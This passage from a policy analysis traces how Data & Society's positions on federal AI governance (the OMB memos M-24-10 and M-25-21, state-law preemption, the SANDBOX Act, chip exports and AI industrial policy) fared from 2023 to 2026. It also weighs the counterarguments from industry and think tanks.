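Young (2024) issued the final memo, M-24-10, under the same title on March 28, 2024. OMB received 208 submissions and explained its choices in a companion document, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at the start of his second term. This did not undo what agencies had done under the order, so M-24-10 stayed in effect for a while (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). Trump then signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise the memo (Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, 2025). On April 3, 2025, OMB's new director replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

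The table compares the institute's requests with the three versions. The column for M-24-10 follows OMB's own account of its changes.

| Request | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the list of presumed uses | Separate lists for rights and safety | Kept in an appendix, with additions and removals | One list of 15 "high-impact" categories, for AI that is "a principal basis" for a decision |
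| Keep the rule against using systems that fail | Comply by August 1, 2024, or stop | Kept; deadline moved to December 1, 2024 | Kept; deadline one year after the memo; limited pilots exempt |
| Make clear that simple machine learning is AI | Technical context "may assist" in reading the definition | Statutory definition kept; automated systems without AI not added | Technical context "should guide" the reading; no system is "too simple" |
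| Make six practices unwaivable | Officer may waive any practice and must tell OMB | Waivers stay, with yearly recertification and public summaries | Officer may waive any practice, with yearly recertification and public summaries |
| Delete "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult | Consult affected groups "to the extent practicable" | Duty stays; a representative group can stand in for the target of an investigation | Offer the public a way to give feedback, "where appropriate" |
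| Add data minimization | Not a minimum practice | Not among the changes OMB describes | Not a minimum practice |
| Explain adverse decisions to individuals | "Strongly encouraged" | No uniform standard for notices | No such duty; human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
| Put the practices into contracts | Recommendations on buying AI | No required contract terms | Recommendations, plus a separate memo on buying AI |
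| Put the practices into grants | No such condition | Outside the memo's scope; agencies encouraged to consider it | No such condition |
| Publish test results in the inventory | Description, risks and how the agency manages them | No stricter duty to publish | Annual public inventory; OMB to set the details |

OMB kept most of what the institute had praised but added little of what it had asked for. The institute's clearest gain in 2024 was on waivers, which became more visible but no harder to grant. Other commenters had asked OMB to ban some uses of AI, but it refused to ban any, saying that the memo already addressed their concerns while allowing beneficial uses.

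M-25-21 keeps more of the structure than one might expect from a memo about "accelerating" AI. Its wording on the definition of AI is close to what Friedler and Chen wanted, and PATTERN would clearly count as AI under it. The inventories were safer than the rest because Congress requires them, so no president can drop them by memo.

But several protections in the draft are missing from Vought's minimum practices. Agencies no longer have to test specifically for disparities between demographic groups, notify people when AI influences a decision about them, or offer an opt-out outside pilot programs. They must still watch for effects that may violate civil rights law. Emotion detection, student monitoring and child custody do not appear on the new list, though Vought says it is not exhaustive.

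Recidivism is still on the list, so PATTERN is still presumptively covered. But the Justice Department could argue that PATTERN's score isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. That argument isn't plausible if the score settles whether a prisoner qualifies for early release, but it might be if staff weigh the score alongside other evidence. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the new practices.

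### The complaint about red tape

When the White House (2025) announced the new memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Critics had made similar arguments about the draft in 2023.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, complained in *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) that OMB was treating "virtually all applications as high-risk" and applying that label more broadly than the EU's AI Act did. It wanted OMB to exclude systems where AI is only "incidental or accessory" to a decision, and to make some practices optional for less risky uses. For most systems, it preferred self-assessment to independent evaluation.

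SIIA's members would benefit from easier sales to government, but some of its points about scope are reasonable. The draft covered decisions to admit people to a benefits system as well as decisions to refuse them, and SIIA wanted it to cover only refusals. SIIA agreed that risk assessments in law enforcement were presumptively high-risk, so its objections do little to support exempting PATTERN.

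A letter from Stanford RegLab (2023), a group that works with agencies on machine learning, is harder to dismiss. Its signatories, who wrote as individuals, included a former US deputy chief technology officer and a former senior official at the Social Security Administration. They supported much of the draft, especially real-world testing. But they worried that an agency would have to follow the same long procedure whether the AI decided a claim or just read the handwriting on the form. As an extreme example, they noted that the Postal Service can't let people who send letters opt out of digit recognition, which dates from 1965.

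The draft required an opt-out only "where practicable", so the post office probably wouldn't have had to offer one. Friedler and Chen wanted to remove this kind of qualifier from the duty to consult, but the post office example shows why OMB might want to keep some of them.

RegLab's larger point was that delay also harms people, because they go on suffering from the old system if a better one spends an extra year in review. By its figures, human decisions on eligibility for food assistance contain errors 44% of the time. The share of unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97% to below 60% when applications surged during the pandemic.

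The letter also asked OMB to let agencies use a biased tool if it is less biased than what it replaces. This is a problem for the rule that Friedler and Chen most wanted to keep. Suppose PATTERN overstates Black prisoners' risk of reoffending, but officials left to their own judgment overstate it more. Banning the tool would make those prisoners worse off. Friedler and Chen's comment does not address this case. A sensible rule would require the agency to measure the old process as well, which would take more testing.

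OMB accepted some of these criticisms. It gave agencies four more months, let them use existing appeals processes, and made clear that negative feedback would not automatically end a project. It declined to sort uses into tiers of risk the way the EU does.

### Who gets the credit?

Among the matches in the table, the list of presumed uses and the rule against failing systems were already in the draft, so the institute's comment can't have put them there. At most, the comment helped defend them against critics like SIIA.

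Many other groups asked for the same changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* compiles requests from nine groups, including Data & Society and the American Civil Liberties Union. Eight of the nine wanted clearer or stricter rules on waivers, four wanted a duty to explain decisions, and three wanted data privacy requirements. Any of the eight could have claimed credit when OMB made waivers more transparent, and OMB might have acted only because so many of them agreed. OMB did not name any commenters in its explanation.

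The five requests that the joint document credits to Data & Society alone are a better test. One was that agencies hire an outside evaluator whenever they buy a high-stakes system, but OMB declined to require any contract terms. Another was to delete "to the extent practicable". OMB describes a clarification on consultation, but it concerns fraud and criminal investigations, whereas Friedler and Chen were worried about agencies short of staff. Even an exact match would be weak evidence, because the document covers only nine groups and the same request may appear in another of the 208 submissions.

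SIIA, one of the institute's opponents, asked OMB to exclude AI that is incidental to a decision, and sixteen months later Vought limited the high-impact category to AI that is "a principal basis" for a decision. That doesn't show that SIIA persuaded him, just as the words "should guide" in the same memo don't show that Friedler and Chen did.

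## What has it argued since the change of administration in 2025?

After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the team largely stopped writing to agencies. Only one of the eight pieces Data & Society lists from 2025 is a formal comment. The rest are briefs and op-eds on subjects such as data centers, military spending and worker surveillance.

The team's main question changed too. In 2023 the team asked what an agency should check before using a system. By January 2026 Chen was asking who should own and direct the AI industry. One of the three questions he and Metcalf put to policymakers in 2024 was already about power, but the subject now dominates his work.

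### AI and efficiency

Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on taking office to cut federal spending and staff, with Elon Musk as its public face. In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, Chen (2025) disputed four claims that he saw behind DOGE's use of AI: that AI can do many federal workers' jobs, that it decides objectively whom to fire and what to cut, that it can find waste and fraud, and that efficiency should be the government's top priority.

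Chen answered the first claim by returning to Duke's sepsis program, which worked only once staff had adapted to it. If government is similar, firing experienced staff removes the people who would make the AI useful. This is a good argument, and it holds even if the AI is excellent. He also called AI "error-laden, biased, inaccurate, and dysfunctional", citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. That description was too sweeping in March 2025 and is more so now.

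On objectivity, he argued that personnel data are often incomplete or biased, and that any rule for choosing cuts contains a policy decision, whether a person or a machine applies it.

Chen's best evidence concerns fraud. Indiana signed a $1 billion contract to automate its public assistance and canceled it in 2009, after more than a million residents had lost or been denied benefits. Fraud by recipients is also rare, and Chen cites a figure that less than 1% of food assistance goes to ineligible households. When fraud is this rare, even a tool that catches most of it can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recipients are cheating, and a tool catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Of the 585 people it flags, 495 will be honest, or about 85%.

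But Indiana's system relied heavily on call centers and document processing, and Chen cites no study of the systems DOGE was using. A program with little fraud can also still make many mistakes. The error rate that Stanford RegLab cited for human decisions on food assistance suggests that better software could fix many of them.

Chen made the fourth claim most strongly. He accepted that agencies can benefit from higher productivity, but wrote that a careful "scalpel" would have the same flaws as Musk's "hacksaw", because government exists to provide services, not to maximize efficiency. He wanted long-term public investment and redistribution. An impact assessment would not have answered his objection, which concerns the purpose of government.

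### The case against a ban on state laws

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax-and-spending bill. Chen and Oduro opposed it on June 18 in *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 about two weeks later (Insurance Journal, *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies*, 2025).

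Chen and Oduro argued that blocking state rules would inhibit innovation. Adam Thierer made the best case for the opposite view in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He argued that AI products become more useful as more people use them, and that differing state rules can make it harder to share data, gain users and make systems work together. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that rules can keep useful products from ever appearing, a loss that is hard to see.

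David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, cited 1,200 state bills in 2026 as evidence of a regulatory patchwork. But the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, points out that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, and that just 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. The patchwork may therefore be less chaotic than Sacks's count implies, though one strict law in California could change what companies do everywhere.

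Chen and Oduro made a stronger argument that a ban would erode protections for workers and consumers. Their examples include state efforts to prevent discriminatory algorithms in government programs, regulate landlords' use of software to set rents, and control AI-generated intimate images made without consent. The 2025 proposal would have blocked the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. It therefore gets little support from the case for a national standard, which is that a single federal law could in principle protect people everywhere, including in states that have done nothing.

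Chen and Oduro also argued that a ban would concentrate the industry's market power and so harm democracy. Many startups take the opposite view. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*, a supporter representing "Little Tech" says that preventing a 50-state patchwork would let startups concentrate on building products. Unlike a startup, Google can afford lawyers in every state, so this objection is a real problem for Chen and Oduro's argument. The objection would be weaker if states applied their strictest rules only to the largest companies.

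### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in September 2025. The bill deals with federal rules and does not change state laws.

A company would apply to OSTP for a waiver, naming the rules it wanted waived and explaining why the benefits of its product outweighed the risks. OSTP would send the application to the agency responsible for each rule. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it did not object. OSTP's director could overrule a refusal on appeal and could also propose waivers. The company would then sign an agreement on how to limit the risks, and could offer its product to consumers. Waivers would last two years at a time and up to ten in total, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*, a summary of the bill.

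Cruz told a hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, Insurance Journal reported. Two weeks later, Chen and Haven called the bill a liability shield and a "free pass for the AI industry" in an op-ed for The Hill, according to Data & Society's summary.

Cruz was right that the bill covers agencies' rules and guidance, not the statutes behind them, but many statutes have little practical effect without the rules. "Liability shield" is also a bit strong, because a waiver mainly protects a company from regulators rather than lawsuits.

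Chen and Haven have a better argument in the bill's definitions than in their slogan. An agency would weigh a product's benefits against risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill limits economic damage to "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. A job applicant rejected by biased software has suffered no injury or property damage, so her loss would be hard to fit into any of the three categories.

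Cato argues that sandboxes let officials watch a new product in use and find gaps in regulation as they appear. The James Madison Institute, which also supports the bill, notes that Arizona and Utah have used sandboxes to look for cheaper ways to provide legal services. These are good reasons for a small, supervised trial. But ten years is a long trial, and a busy agency's silence is poor evidence that it agrees. The bill would be much easier to defend if waivers ended after two years and silence counted as a refusal.

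### Preemption since then

Chen and Oduro correctly predicted that a federal ban would return even if it failed in the budget. On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* describes as an attempt to sidestep Congress. The Justice Department then intervened against Colorado's AI law, a court blocked enforcement, and legislators advanced a narrower replacement (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork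 of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes that Trump's power to veto heavier regulation will lead to a light-touch compromise.

### Chips and China

In October 2025 Chen turned to competition with China in *Great Power Antinomies*, an essay for Phenomenal World. He asked why the administration had let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China after officials had for years treated the country's access to American chips as a security threat. Nvidia's chief executive had persuaded Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips. Chen argued that security officials and technology companies wanted different things, and that the companies, which needed foreign customers, were winning.

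Chen also thinks the export controls failed. He argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek either built its R1 model without restricted chips, which would show that China can do without them, or got them illegally, which would show that the controls can be evaded. He overlooks the possibility that the controls still raise China's costs and slow it down even if some chips get through. Chen is more persuasive on poorer countries, which he expects to rent AI from American or Chinese companies without learning to build their own. His aside that "superintelligence" is "likely vaporware" looks less plausible now than when he wrote it.

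### The Big AI State

In *The Big AI State*, published on January 21, Chen (2026) argued that the Trump administration was coordinating the market by reducing the risk of building data centers and power plants, opening foreign markets, and buying shares in suppliers. He rejected the common view that Trump was simply deregulating AI.

The main domestic obstacle is electricity. American data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than 4% of the national total, and Chen cites a projection of 426 by 2030. Trump ordered agencies to exempt more data center, coal and nuclear projects from environmental review and to lease federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The data center order also promised loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output in advance, but OSTP had given no details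 when Chen wrote. The largest sum he mentions is indirect support, an estimated $19 billion that the government lost in 2025 by exempting computer equipment from tariffs.

Trump also signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program on July 23, 2025, the same day as the data center order. Companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, and the Commerce Department selects some for help with federal financing. The AI Action Plan's main author said the primary aim was to get AI data centers built abroad. Chen's most concrete example is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced it less than a week after the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have leading American chips. The announcement came two months before the export program existed, so the project is an example of diplomacy helping a company,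 not of the program working.

The government made its biggest share purchase in the chipmaker Intel, paying $8.9 billion for 9.9%. It also paid $400 million for 15% of MP Materials, the largest American producer of rare earths, which are used in magnets and electronics. The Pentagon also lent MP $150 million, guaranteed a minimum price for some of its products, and promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years.

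Chen argues that the public takes on the risk of AI investment without sharing the rewards. This is fair for tax breaks and loan guarantees, but not for Intel, where the government gains if the shares rise. On Intel, he objects instead that the government got no board seats and showed little interest in influencing the company.

### Is it one industrial policy?

Trump has promised to use "every tool at our disposal" to build the world's most powerful AI infrastructure. The administration's reasons are security and growth. It wants domestic supplies of chips and minerals, and other countries to build on American technology before they adopt China's. The argument is strong for rare earths, because the US imports about 80% of what it uses and China has restricted exports. Chen grants that the approach "has its own logic" if the goal is technological dominance.

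The evidence for a single, coordinated policy is weaker. Chen concedes that the public sums are "modest" for now. The Intel purchase equaled less than 3% of the roughly $342 billion that five large technology companies invested in AI and data centers in 2025, and it used money from an existing program for chipmakers. Stargate, the $500 billion American data center venture that opens Chen's account, involves no public funds. The $19 billion is relief from tariffs that Trump imposed. Biden had already ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI, and his administration created the diplomatic group that now coordinates the exports. Chen's own essay on chips also describes an administration with conflicting aims.

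"Industrial policy" is a fair name for all this, but it looks more like a shared goal and a collection of tools than one plan. Chen himself calls it "incipient". He also overstates the contrast with deregulation, since waiving environmental reviews, a good part of his first category, is deregulation. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint at OSTP, also rejects the simpler story of deregulation. She published "The mirage of AI deregulation" in *Science* the same month and joined a Data & Society discussion of the administration's first year.

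Later events have supported some of Chen's claims more than others. He warned that households would pay for data centers through their electricity bills, and by November 2026 Republicans were looking for ways to limit those costs, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). He also doubted that enough people would pay for AI and thought a market crash was possible, but AI companies' revenue has since grown very fast and the market has not crashed.

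### What Chen would do instead

Chen wants the government to keep its power over the industry but redirect it. Where the public owns shares, he suggests board seats, vetoes, places for workers' representatives, limits on share buybacks, and conditions on unions and the climate. He also raises the possibility of running whole sectors as public utilities, paying for research outside the big companies, and requiring companies to transfer technology to poorer countries. He presents many of these ideas as questions for further work, without estimating their costs or ranking them.

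Chen asks how to keep publicly owned companies free of partisan influence when the presidency changes hands, and his plan depends on the answer. If the government had a veto over Intel's decisions, Trump would be using it now. Chen notes that a president could pressure a company just by threatening to sell its shares. He recommends transparency rules and structured oversight, which would help, but a president determined to interfere could probably get around them.

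In March 2026 Data & Society applied similar thinking to the workplace in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, which argues that policy can do more than set "narrowly scoped guardrails" or include workers' views in the design of technology without assuring them any benefit. One trend it describes is "occupational erosion", in which companies use data from workers to build AI and then treat those workers' skills as worth less. In 2023 the institute had put much of its effort into getting affected people consulted, but it now doubts that consultation is worth much unless those people also share in the gains.

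The Center for Data Innovation fears that the new Congress will go in roughly this direction. It describes a possible alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists, led by Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, that might favor pauses in AI development, heavy taxes on AI companies and public stakes in their wealth. It argues that this agenda would constrain American companies and reduce AI's economic benefits. Only part of this applies to Chen, whose brief proposes no pause. The center also wants more federal money for AI research and a national strategy for robotics, which is industrial policy too. It disagrees with Chen mainly over how much control workers and the public should get in return.
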